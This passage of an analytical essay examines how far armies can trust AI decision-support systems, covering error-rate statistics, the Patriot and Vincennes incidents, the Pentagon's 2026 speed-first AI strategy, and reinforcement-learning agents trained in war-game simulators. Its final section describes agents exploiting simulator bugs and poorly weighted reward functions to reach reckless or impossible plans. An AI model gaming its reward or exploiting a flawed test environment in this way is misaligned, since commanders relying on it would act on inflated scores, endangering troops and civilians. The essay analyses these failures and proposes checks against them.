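A perfect score in 300 trials therefore still allows about 1 percent of recommendations to be bad. Dividing three by the number of trials gives roughly the same limit, so testers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to lower it to 0.1 percent. The trials must also be separate events, because 300 frames from a film of one tank are closer to one trial than to 300.

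Breaking the record down by conditions leaves far fewer trials for each one. If only ten of the 300 trials took place in snow, those ten successes are compatible with a failure rate in snow as high as 26 percent.

The same arithmetic can test whether agreement is safe. If three models share the flaw in the earlier example, checking 50 of their unanimous answers against the truth gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error. Confirming the rate of 0.14 percent would take about 2,200 unanimous answers with no errors. A large shared flaw can therefore be found with fairly few checks, but only if the test includes the cases that trigger it.

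### When conditions change

These limits hold only while new cases resemble the tested ones. Probasco and colleagues note that a model trained to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston would not necessarily work in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks very different. They also point out that models which had successfully predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits.

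Figures for old software are also a poor guide to newer versions. The early Maven's error rate of more than half in Somalia is no more evidence about the version American forces used in 2026 than a good score from the same period would be.

A record can mislead even if the software works exactly as it did in the test. Suppose a detector flags 95 percent of tanks and 1 percent of other vehicles. In a test where half the vehicles are tanks, 99 percent of its alerts are correct. On a road where one vehicle in a thousand is a tank, the share of correct alerts is

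$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.001}{0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 0.09$$

More than nine in ten alerts would now be false, so a commander also needs to know how common targets are where she is.

An enemy can deliberately raise a system's error rate. Suppose a detector misses 1 percent of vehicles in testing because it misses every vehicle under one kind of net and no others. An enemy who notices which vehicles survive can put that net on half of his force, and the detector will then miss 50 percent. The 1 percent figure was accurate, but only for cases that nobody had chosen for their difficulty.

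CSET advises commanders to decide when, where and in what context their forces may use a decision-support system, and to prepare those forces to adjust its settings as conditions and risk tolerance change. It also recommends formal qualifications for operators in lethal operations, regular certification of units, and a designated officer in each unit to record faults and mistakes.

Under rules like these, a battalion might have authority to rely on a detector over desert in daylight. If snow fell, that authority would lapse until analysts had checked a new sample. If they checked sixty local detections in a row and found no errors, the highest plausible error rate would be about 5 percent. Checking that many is practical for tanks in clear images, but much less so for headquarters, because staff may need days to confirm whether a single building is one.

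This remains advice for American forces because the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover such software, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways note in *AI Decision Support Systems*.

### Whether past reliability is enough

In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, Pfaff (2026) argues that even a good record is too weak a standard. He describes computational reliabilism, which justifies trust in a system by four indicators: verification and validation, robustness, a history of successes and failures, and expert judgement. He objects that this treats reliability as a property of the outputs and not of the process that generates them. Like Boothby, he worries about models that are right for the wrong reasons, and adds that in a complex environment past performance offers little assurance about a new situation.

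He accepts the approach for programs that identify vehicles, because operators can check the sensor data and developers can retrain the model when it is wrong. He objects mainly to using it for plans and assessments of enemy intent. Counting successful plans doesn't measure the quality of the advice, because the best available plan may still fail and one based on a spurious correlation may succeed.

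The number of operations to judge the system by would also be very small. If a planning system gave ten similar operations a 70 percent chance of success and seven succeeded, the result would match the forecast exactly but would still be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent. No army fights hundreds of similar operations against an enemy whose methods stay the same.

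Pfaff (2026) adds in a shorter article, *From Reliability to Fit*, that a better record can make people less careful. He cites an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can often be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because its users stop paying attention. Suppose one system is wrong 5 percent of the time and its wary operators catch four errors in five. Uncaught errors then make up 1 percent of its recommendations. If a better system is wrong only 2 percent of the time but its relaxed operators catch three errors in ten, uncaught errors make up 1.4 percent. The second system would have the better record if only the software were tested, so testers should measure the software and its operators together.

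Pfaff would judge the whole system of people, software and data by how well it fits its environment. Commanders and staffs would ask whether it presents relevant information clearly, generates plausible explanations of events, and improves with feedback. They would repeat the assessment in every decision cycle and look for drift.

This list is sensible but harder to score than an error rate. The monograph also draws on cognitive resonance, a 0-to-1 measure of how closely a system's recommendations match the decision-maker's evolving preferences and expectations. A system could score well by recommending whatever the commander already had in mind. Assessing fit over repeated cycles also produces a record, though it covers the whole headquarters and not just the model.

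Pfaff writes that commanders and staffs don't need total explainability, since they already use many tools whose workings they don't fully understand. They trust those tools because someone has calibrated them, procedures limit their use, and colleagues are expected to challenge the results.

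## The case for putting speed first

Running tests, following procedures, handling questions from colleagues and reading explanations all take time. Some officials and officers argue that the delay can cause more deaths than acting on a wrong recommendation.

Suppose a base has 90 seconds' warning of what may be a missile, and its decision-support system recommends firing an interceptor. If the recommendation is wrong, the base will probably waste an interceptor. If it is right and the commander spends two minutes studying the reasons, the missile will land first. Almost anyone would fire. The case for speed depends on how much of war resembles this example.

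### How delay loses battles

Military writers often describe fighting as a loop in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, argues that AI shortens the loop and gives the advantage to whichever side can act coherently at a computer's speed. The argument against waiting for explanations goes like this:

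1. Both sides go round the loop again and again, each reacting to what the other has just done.
2. The side that gets round sooner acts on fresher information.
3. Its action changes the situation, so the slower side's decision, when it comes, fits a situation that has already passed.
4. An enemy that doesn't wait for explanations therefore sets the pace, and a commander who insists on them falls further behind with every round.

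The second step can be made exact. If a rocket launcher drives off at speed $v$ in an unknown direction, then after a delay $t$ it could be anywhere in an area of

$$A = \pi (vt)^2$$

If a launcher drives away at 40 kilometres an hour, a two-minute delay leaves about 5.6 square kilometres to search, and a six-minute delay leaves about 50. Tripling the delay makes the area nine times larger, and the launcher may fire again in the meantime.

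Delay can also make an attack less lawful. If a commander spends an hour studying the system's reasons for targeting the bus in the Red Cross example, the bus may be carrying civilians again by the time she finishes, and those reasons will be out of date. And if a rule requiring explanations, though meant to keep attacks lawful, helps an army lose to one that ignores the law of war, civilians will be left under the control of the second army.

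The argument is serious, but its fourth step assumes that studying the reasons for a recommendation delays the attack. That is true for an incoming missile, often true for a moving launcher, and seldom true for a bridge, which staff can study a week ahead. The second step also assumes that the fresh information is correct.

### Hegseth's memorandum

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth adopted a version of this argument on 9 January 2026, in an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself. He wrote that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He added that his department should treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

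The memorandum set up seven projects, each with a first demonstration due within six months. One of them develops AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", which means everything up to the strike itself. Hegseth also ordered officials to

- arrange for forces to receive the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release
- report every month on how fast the projects deploy software and complete operational cycles
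- convene a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute
- write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services within 180 days.

He listed test and evaluation among the areas where officials must remove "blockers". In a speech that month, quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said that the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks". The unclassified memorandum doesn't mention explainability, and comes closest when it promises "interpretable results" from a project on deterrence.

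Most of this concerns how fast the Pentagon buys and fields software. An army could install a new model every month and still give a commander an hour to question each target, so accepting "imperfect alignment" in procurement doesn't commit her to accepting an unexplained nomination. But the orders still affect her, because if her unit receives a new model every few months, there will be little time to build a record that would justify relying on each one. Putting speed first therefore conflicts with the case for tested records as well as the case for explanations.

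The results so far are mixed. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, credit the strategy with clearing away rules that should have been removed long ago. But they report that the department missed its July deadline for the demonstrations and had said nothing about the projects' status by mid-August. In May it increased the number of companies cleared to supply advanced models to its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in the staff and facilities needed to evaluate them.

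In June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the same order that called for an update of the directive on autonomous weapons. It requires agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay" and to ensure by rigorous testing that they are reliable and controllable. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from governance first to adoption first, while the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* emphasises its new restraints. The text supports both readings. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum makes no office responsible for assurance and provides no money for the work. It does give defence and intelligence chiefs 120 days to submit standard test methods.

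The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has since found that the Pentagon has few people to do this work. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that the office for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts in February and that 29 of 64 planned efforts were incomplete in April. Hegseth's memorandum can't be the only cause, because the department's responsible AI council had already stopped meeting between late 2024 and August 2025.

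### Machines that had only seconds

Armies have acted on unexplained machine outputs for decades in air and missile defence. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the practice in the US Army, where Hawley worked on the Patriot missile system as a psychologist for more than 35 years. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. In automatic mode, the commander has in effect accepted the system's recommendations before seeing them.

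A contractor's engineer told Hawley that Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything present during a nuclear war would be hostile. Patriot operates in lower and far more crowded skies, and Hawley's early studies found the mode's rules too "brittle", meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. It reversed this in the 1991 Gulf War because intercepting a ballistic missile is too complex and too quick for a person to control each step.

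The 2003 invasion of Iraq provided the best evidence for that decision. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it defended. It certainly stopped eight and probably the ninth, and none caused damage or deaths. But Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first aircraft shot down was a British Tornado, which the system classified as a missile attacking its radar. Commanders then wanted targets checked again before any shot, so they put the launchers on standby and left the system in automatic mode. Some days later, interference between radars produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley thinks the director only wanted the launchers prepared, and either didn't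 know or had forgotten that the batteries below him were still in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired and destroyed a US Navy F-18.

Commanders had created a pause but hadn't ensured that anyone would use it to examine the track. The crews were also poorly prepared for that. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quoted an Army briefing that said Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had "atrophied".

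Patriot's error rate was tiny by one measure and alarming by another. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the system shot down

$$\frac{2}{41{,}000} \approx 0.005\%$$

of friendly flights, or one in 20,500. Yet there were only nine real missiles, so friendly aircraft made up two of its 11 engagements, or 18 percent. Operators had learned to trust software suited to heavy missile attacks, and they used it in a sky where friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

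Patriot's record supports automatic firing when missiles arrive in large numbers and the sky is otherwise nearly empty, but not whenever time is short. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, even though it expected future wars to be more demanding.

### The USS Vincennes

The crew of the Vincennes made nearly the opposite mistake, because their system had correct data and they didn't look at it. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas airport, which Iran's air force also used. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the airliner as it climbed along a civilian air corridor.

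*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a US Navy history, describes how the crew came to believe they were watching an F-14 fighter. They picked up a military identification signal, most likely from an F-14 on the ground, and an operator attributed it to the airliner. A sailor checked the flight schedule but missed the flight, partly because the room was dark and the plane had left 27 minutes late. Aegis had also given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy jet far away. When Captain Will Rogers asked about the old number, he heard that the aircraft was descending, which was true of the Navy jet.

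The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988) instead attributed the false reports of a descent to stress and expectation. One sailor kept announcing, and eventually yelling, that the aircraft was diving at the ship. The officer advising Rogers on air threats believed the sailor. According to General George Crist, the regional commander, a glance at the display in front of that officer would have shown the aircraft climbing.

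Crist estimated that Rogers had less than a minute to make the final decision. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended Rogers, writing that nobody in combat can "double check every piece of data" and that captains must go with the weight of the evidence. If the aircraft had been an attacking F-14, Rogers might have lost his ship by waiting for certainty.

But Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles and waited until about ten, because he had detected no fighter radar. The airliner was covering six miles a minute, so the delay gave the crew about 100 seconds, which the officer advising him never used to check its altitude. Rogers also caused some of the time pressure himself. He had taken the ship into Iranian waters, against standing orders, after the gunboats fired near his helicopter, and Crowe noted that working so close to an airfield severely reduced the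 advantages of Aegis's long-range radar.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, treat the case as algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis identified an airliner and the crew rejected its answer. But Crowe wrote that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and left that to human judgement, so the crew had no correct recommendation to reject. The system did provide correct data, but nobody read it. Crowe proposed displaying the word "ascending" or "descending" on the ship's large screen, which would have given Rogers the crucial evidence in about a second.

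The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, had worked out that the aircraft was an airliner. His radar showed it climbing, and it didn't react when he aimed his missile radar at it. He kept this to himself because he assumed the Vincennes, with its Aegis system, had better information.

### Errors, rivals and escalation

Speed does not help a commander who is making the wrong decision. Kane and Chaudhry add that it can defeat its own purpose, because operators learn to distrust and work around a model if nobody has mapped how it fails. Hegseth answers that use in the field is itself a test. His memorandum calls for putting AI in operators' hands, collecting feedback within days and updating the software faster than the enemy can adapt. That could work well for software that sorts supply requests, where mistakes do little harm and are easy to see. But the Patriot force also changed its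 procedures quickly after it shot down the Tornado, and the change contributed to the shootdown of the F-18.

A rival that rushes may field systems that are just as brittle. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes a Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, in which AI-guided drones beyond their operators' control were searching for fuel canisters near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and killed three civilians who were running for shelter.

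Advocates of speed can reply that even a brittle weapon forces its opponents to respond quickly. If one drone in ten goes astray, the defenders still have to deal with the other nine, and an army that cares little about civilian deaths has less reason to slow down. In *‘It’s not science fiction’*, Barrett (2026) reports that industry executives at a US Air Force conference warned of "fast and reckless" enemy AI agents. One of them, from a company that makes anti-drone weapons, said that the time to respond had fallen to seconds. This is a good reason to automate defence against drones, but a much weaker reason to hurry a plan of attack, since an enemy who acts quickly on bad recommendations will make mistakes that a more careful opponent can exploit.

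Escalation is a harder objection to answer, because each side can take the other's haste as evidence of an attack. On the morning of the Vincennes disaster, an Iranian boat fired a short burst near the American helicopter, probably as a warning. The cruiser raced towards the boats, two of them turned towards it, and the Americans took the turn as an attack and opened fire. Something similar happened between friendly forces in Iraq, according to an account in the AI Incident Database. An American F-16 pilot learned that a radar had targeted him, assumed it was hostile and fired a missile at what turned out to be a Patriot battery. If software on both sides had recommended each step within seconds, people would have had even less time to realise the mistake.

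The best reply is that fast machines can give people more time. Crowe wrote that Aegis's long-range radar lets operators gather data and make considered judgements. A crew that can intercept a missile late can also hold fire for longer. Annett would require a person's approval for decisions that commit a force to fighting, but let supervised machines take the initiative where tempo matters more. The time gained would reduce the danger if commanders used it for judgement. They could also use it for more strikes, and the monthly reports Hegseth ordered track cycle times and deployment speed. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval alone may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

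## How models trained in simulation reach unexpected strategies

Software that proposes battle plans often learns by fighting simulated battles, and some of its plans look strange to experienced officers. A strange plan may be a good idea that people had missed, or it may result from a training score that omits something the commander cares about or a simulator that misrepresents the real world. An officer may not be able to tell which from reading the plan, and a good record in the same simulator won't show it either.

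### Why armed forces train in simulation

An image detector can learn from pictures that people have labelled, but no army has an archive of a hundred thousand battles showing what followed from each decision. Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026) write in *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* that data from real aircraft is scarce, costly to gather and often classified. Records of past battles also don't show what would have happened if the losing side had tried something else. A simulator can replay the same battle with different plans as many times as needed.

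Training in simulation takes many replays of the same battle. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes two "artificial commanders" from the US Army Research Laboratory. One learned in StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game that the researchers altered to resemble a brigade attack across a desert riverbed. Its training took more than 40 million steps, or about five days on 35 processors. The other learned the same attack in OpSim, a military planning simulator, which ran 212,000 battles in 44 hours. The attack lasts about eight hours in real time, so 212,000 real battles would take more than 190 years.

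### How reinforcement learning works

Both agents learned by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. Black and Darken (2024) set out its standard terms in *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming*, and the OpSim agent is an example of how those terms fit together.

1. The *state*, $s$, is what the agent receives about the battle at one moment. In OpSim it included a unit's position, damage, fuel and ammunition use, and the enemy units its sensors could detect.
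2. The *policy*, $\pi(s,a)$, gives the probability of choosing each *action* $a$ in that state. The OpSim agent had 12 actions, such as moving forward, halting, firing and calling for artillery. At the start of training its choices are close to random.
3. The simulator works out what happens next and returns a *reward*, $r$. The OpSim agent gained 1 point for destroying an enemy unit and half a point for damaging one. It lost the same amounts for its own units, plus a hundredth of a point at every step for each kilometre to its goal.
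4. When the battle ends, the training program adds up the rewards. It usually counts later ones a little less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

5. A second part of the network has meanwhile learned to predict this total. If it predicted 3 and the battle earned 5, the program adjusts the weights to make the actions in that battle more likely. If the battle earned 1, it makes them less likely.
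6. The program repeats all of this over many thousands of battles, until the rewards stop rising.

Small choices by developers can change an agent's behaviour a good deal. One such choice is the discount factor $\gamma$, which sets how much the agent values later rewards. A reward that arrives 100 steps later keeps 37 percent of its value when $\gamma$ is 0.99, but almost none when $\gamma$ is 0.9. Goecks and colleagues report that in earlier work by Boron and Darken, changing $\gamma$ changed which principles of war the agent's behaviour followed.

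Nobody writes tactics into the policy, and none of these six steps records the reason for an action. The result is a neural network as hard to interpret as the one that labels tanks, although researchers have built tools that try to explain such agents. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a survey of military uses, notes that these systems can discover strategies people would never consider, if only because nobody has time to play millions of games. It adds that this ability also makes them hard to predict.

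### A good idea that people had missed

The best-known example is a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, in its March 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Move 37 of the second game put a stone where professionals hardly ever play so early. AlphaGo estimated from human games that a person would choose that move about once in 10,000 times. Some commentators thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and the match by four games to one.

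Move 37 is good evidence that training by self-play can produce sound ideas that experts would reject, and Hill and Blair hope for military plans of the same kind. But a surprising move in Go can't come from simulator error, because the rules during training are exactly the rules of the match. It also can't come from an incomplete reward, because winning is all that either player wants. No war game guarantees an exact simulator or a complete reward, so a surprising military plan could result from a flaw in either.

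A model trained in a perfect simulator can still learn a flawed policy. In his fourth game against AlphaGo, Lee Sedol played a surprising move. Millions of practice games had not prepared the program for that position, and it replied badly and lost.

The OpSim agent may also have found a sound strategy. It fought only with its most lethal companies, which had Abrams tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles, and kept its vulnerable units out of the battle. With this strategy, it lost an average of 0.4 units and destroyed 8.4 enemy units over 100 test battles, while a commander program built on military doctrine lost about 4 and destroyed 5.4. All 100 tests took place in OpSim, so they can't show whether real tanks would do as well without the units left behind, even though an officer could easily believe in the plan.

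### A score that leaves something out

A policy can also surprise people because its reward isn't quite what they wanted. Suppose a planning agent's reward is the number of enemy units destroyed minus half the number of its own units lost:

$$R = E - \tfrac{1}{2}L$$

Suppose a model is trained in simulation to maximise the number of enemy units destroyed minus half the number of its own units lost. A conventional attack that destroys 60 enemy units and loses 20 scores 50. A reckless attack that destroys 81 and loses 60 scores 51, so training will favour it, although it loses 40 more units to destroy 21 more of the enemy. The fault is in the scoring rule, which either gives losses too little weight or lacks a term for having enough troops left to fight the next day, and it can occur even if the simulator is perfectly accurate.

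Goecks and colleagues saw a similar problem: their policies sacrificed units whenever that raised the final score. They had already included a penalty for losses, but found it hard to balance against the other goals. Dantas and colleagues found another version of the problem in simulated fights between pairs of aircraft. When they rewarded each aircraft separately, for example for closing on an opponent, the aircraft pursued conflicting goals and left the formation uncovered. The aircraft cooperated when rewarded as a team, though the researchers compared the two approaches only informally.

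One remedy is to keep adding terms to the reward, as Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues (2025) did in *Advancing Military Decision Support*. Working for Airbus and the German armed forces, they train agents to carry out a battalion plan that an officer has drawn on a map, so that the officer can see where the plan fails. At first the reward covered approaching the target, capturing it and keeping units alive. To make the agents follow the plan as well, the researchers added points for staying near the assigned route and penalties for leaving it. The reward grew to more than 200 lines of code, which the researchers found hard to understand, and the agents still didn't follow the plan reliably.

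Blocking forbidden actions worked better. If a company has orders to follow a road, the software removes every move that would take it off the road, so the reward can be simple again. This helps commanders because a person can read a list of forbidden actions much more easily than a 200-line reward. But the company then can't leave the road to avoid an ambush. The researchers acknowledge that such limits may prevent an agent from finding the best strategy, so blocking actions can rule out good unexpected strategies as well as bad ones.

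### When the simulator is wrong

Suppose the agent with the simple reward proposes a deep advance behind enemy lines, and the simulator ignores fuel. The tanks never stop in the simulator, but in reality they would run out of fuel halfway and the enemy would surround them. The conventional attack would do as well in reality as in simulation because it stays near its supplies.

| Plan | Enemy units destroyed | Own units lost | Score |
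|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional attack | 60 | 20 | 60 − 10 = 50 |
| Deep advance, simulated | 80 | 20 | 80 − 10 = 70 |
| Deep advance, real | 30 | 60 | 30 − 30 = 0 |

The agent recommends the deep advance because 70 is more than 50. A careful staff might run it again many times before accepting it. If the score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95 percent confidence interval for its average is about

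$$70 \pm 2 \times \frac{20}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The staff would put the average between 66 and 74 after 100 runs, and between 69.6 and 70.4 after 10,000. More runs average out the simulated luck of battle but don't correct for the missing fuel, so the staff become more certain of a number that is wrong by 70 points.

Searching through more plans makes the problem worse. Suppose 10,000 plans are all worth exactly 50 points in reality, but the simulator misjudges each one by a different amount, and these errors follow a normal curve with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 10 points. The plan at the top of the list will simply be the one with the most flattering error. For $n$ plans with independent errors, the average size of that error is

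$$\sigma\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal curve and $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that an error falls below $x$ standard deviations. The formula multiplies the chance that one plan's error equals $x$ by the chance that all the others are smaller, and any of the $n$ plans could be the winner. It gives about $1.54\sigma$ for ten plans and $3.85\sigma$ for 10,000. The best of ten would therefore appear to be worth about 65 points and the best of 10,000 about 89, although every one of them is worth 50.

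Real plans differ in quality, so a longer search also finds better ones. If true quality varies as much as the simulator's errors do, the best-scoring of 10,000 plans will on average be overrated by about 27 points, but also better than the typical plan by about the same amount. A commander would be right to prefer that plan, but should expect it to perform worse in practice than in simulation.

This is the optimistic case, because the errors are modest and evenly spread. A software bug can be rare but have an enormous effect. Suppose one plan in 1,000 exploits a bug that doubles its score. A staff that compares ten plans has about a 1 percent chance of including such a plan, while a search through 10,000 will almost certainly include at least one and rank it first. Reinforcement learning may need fewer attempts than that, because it keeps adjusting the policy towards whatever scored well.

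### Exploits in war games

In early experiments, Goecks and other Army researchers found that their agent was sending armoured units across terrain that was supposed to be impassable. A fault in the simulator allowed this, and the agent earned reward for taking the route. The researchers warn that people often miss such exploits during training and discover them only by examining the finished policy closely.

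The researchers could spot this error because tanks on a map were driving over ground marked as impassable. A subtler error would be harder to see. For the StarCraft II version, they took weapon ranges from open sources but had to estimate each weapon's damage and each unit's durability, and they chose values that would keep the fight challenging for both sides. That makes sense for an experiment, but a tactic that works only because a tank survives three hits instead of two would look normal on the screen.

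Park, Vindiola and colleagues (2022) report in *Deep reinforcement learning to assist command and control* that training in a related Army project had an "unexpected but significant role" in improving the war game itself, because the agent discovered and exploited weaknesses in the game's design. Game studios deliberately use the technique to find such weaknesses. In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues (2021) used agents at Electronic Arts to find bugs and exploits in several types of game. Commanders should be cautious about plans produced this way, at least until the simulation's flaws have been fixed, because the plans may rely on those flaws.

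DARPA's *Gamebreaker AI Effort Gets Under Way* (2020) announced nine teams that would each try to unbalance two games. DARPA called a game balanced if players of equal skill each win about half the time. The teams had to measure that balance and find the tactics or rule changes that upset it most, because armies seek unfair advantages over their opponents. DARPA hoped to apply the same algorithms later to the simulated war games that train American forces.

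Unexpected strategies found in simulation are hard to interpret. Breaking Defense's *DARPA Wants Wargame AI To Never Fight Fair* reports that Northrop Grumman chose Command: Modern Operations, a detailed simulator that models real ships, aircraft and missiles from public data. A company director said it would let the team explore "the implicit beliefs a weapon system developer had". If an agent wins by firing a certain missile from beyond the enemy's reach, the missile may really have that advantage, or someone may have entered too long a range for it in the simulator.

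As a check, Gamebreaker required teams to try the AI from their first game on a second one. This could show whether a method of finding imbalances works more widely, but not whether a particular tactic would work outside the game where an agent found it. One team, for example, chose StarCraft II and Google Research Football, and a trick that wins at the first has no counterpart in the second.

### From AlphaDogfight to a real F-16

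The best public evidence of how agents trained in simulation perform in the real world comes from fighter aircraft. These agents fly the aircraft rather than advise a pilot, but they learn the same way as the planning agents.

In August 2020 DARPA held the final of the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between eight teams whose programs flew simulated F-16s in one-against-one dogfights. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the contest from the point of view of the Johns Hopkins laboratory that built the simulator and supplied practice opponents. The best of these opponents had learned by self-play, in which the newest version of an agent fought frozen copies of its predecessors and joined them once it won often enough.

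The winning program, from a small company, Heron Systems, then fought a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course, who flew with a virtual reality headset. It won all five fights. In most of them it flew straight at him and hit him with gunfire as the two aircraft met, a difficult shot that fighter pilots seldom take. He survived those first passes only in the fifth fight, by manoeuvring hard out of the plane of the attack.

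The head-on attack may have been a good idea, as move 37 was, but DeMay and colleagues note that the leading agents also had some unrealistic advantages, including "perfect state information". The simulator gave the program the other aircraft's exact position and movement at every moment, which a real jet's sensors could not do. This information helps more with a shot that needs very precise aim than with a slow turning fight. The 5–0 score therefore shows that the program could beat an expert in that simulator, but not how much of the margin came from its tactics.

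DARPA next moved agents into the X-62A, an F-16 modified for experiments. Software from four developers flew it in December 2022 with a safety pilot on board. The opponents and weapons were simulated. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results".

According to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), engineers then made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. They added safety rules to the agents' software and sometimes revised it within a day. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said it was critical to fly the agents to check how live flight differs from the simulator. The test team began with defensive manoeuvres before moving on to nose-to-nose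 attacks. In September 2023 the X-62A fought a crewed F-16, coming within 2,000 feet of it at 1,200 miles an hour. The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights.

These flights are strong evidence that agents trained in simulation can fly a real fighter safely after extensive correction, but much weaker evidence about their tactics. Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) reports that officials withheld the number of wins and losses on national security grounds, so outsiders can't tell whether the agents kept the advantage they had in the simulator. The commandant of the Test Pilot School, Colonel James Valpiani, also said there was no route to certifying an aircraft flown by machine learning.

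By July 2026 an AI agent was flying an F-16 from the ordinary fleet, with a switch that let the pilot take back control. Valpiani, by then a brigadier general managing the programme, told DARPA (2026) that "many hard questions remain" about how well such agents perform in the confusion of war and how much people can trust them.

### How staff can check a surprising plan

A staff with a few days to spare could run the deep advance in a second simulator built by different people. If that simulator tracks fuel, the tanks will run out and stop, and the score will fall sharply. A second simulator also corrects the inflated score that comes from picking the best of many simulated plans. The plan scored 89 in the first simulator because it had the most favorable of 10,000 errors. In a simulator with unrelated errors, it would on average score its true 50.

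Testing a strategy in a second simulator may not reveal an error, because the two simulators may share it, as two AI models can. Agents may also be hard to move between simulators. Goecks and colleagues used the same attack in StarCraft II and OpSim, but they trained a separate agent for each, with different inputs and actions. Their results don't show whether either agent's tactics would have worked in the other simulator.

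Varying the assumptions is cheaper. Staff can make the enemy stronger, the roads slower or the weather worse and see when the plan stops working. Suppose they find a way to include fuel, and the deep advance scores 70 if supplies arrive and 0 if they don't. The conventional attack scores 50 either way. If $p$ is the chance that supplies arrive, the deep advance has the higher average score only when

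$$70p > 50 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > 0.71$$

The commander can now ask her supply officer a useful question without knowing anything about how the agent arrived at the plan. She might also reject the gamble at 80 percent if losing the force would lose the war.

Staff should also vary the information the agent receives. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (2024) points out that researchers usually test command agents on the assumption that nobody has corrupted their inputs. A staff could hide some enemy units, delay reports or insert false ones. But these variations test only the assumptions that somebody has thought of. The original simulator has no fuel setting, and an officer who doesn't notice this will vary everything else and wrongly conclude that the deep advance is robust.

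Simulated opponents are often too predictable, and having people play the enemy helps with this. Dantas and colleagues used opponents that followed fixed rules written by experts, and they warn that their policy may have learned to beat only those opponents. Möbius and colleagues tested plans against a side that strictly followed its own plan. A human opponent who sees tanks racing past can attack their fuel lorries, but only if the game includes lorries. In the Brazilian simulation every aircraft stays at the same altitude, so no pilot could escape by diving. An umpire with authority to overrule the computer would help with such omissions, since an experienced one might ask how the tanks refuelled.

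People can play only a few games, though. If a plan has a weakness that a good opponent would find in one game out of 20, the chance that ten games miss it is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

Officers who play the enemy in a wargame may act as they expect the enemy to act. An officer who has always assumed that the enemy will defend a certain town will probably defend it in the game.

Live trials are the best protection against simulator errors nobody has thought of, because real tanks burn fuel even if the simulator leaves it out. Driving a single company along a similar route would expose the flaw in the deep advance within a day. But a trial has no enemy trying to kill anyone, rarely involves a whole brigade, and may show the real enemy what is coming. Trials are also few. Even if all 21 X-62A test flights had been trouble-free dogfights with the same software, which in fact changed constantly,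 the true failure rate could still be as high as 13 percent per flight.

All four checks can miss a faulty reward, since a reckless plan may work in reality as it did in simulation. To catch a faulty reward, staff have to ignore the score and let the commander decide whether she wants the whole outcome: how many units are left, what ground they hold, how many civilians died and what the force could do the next day.

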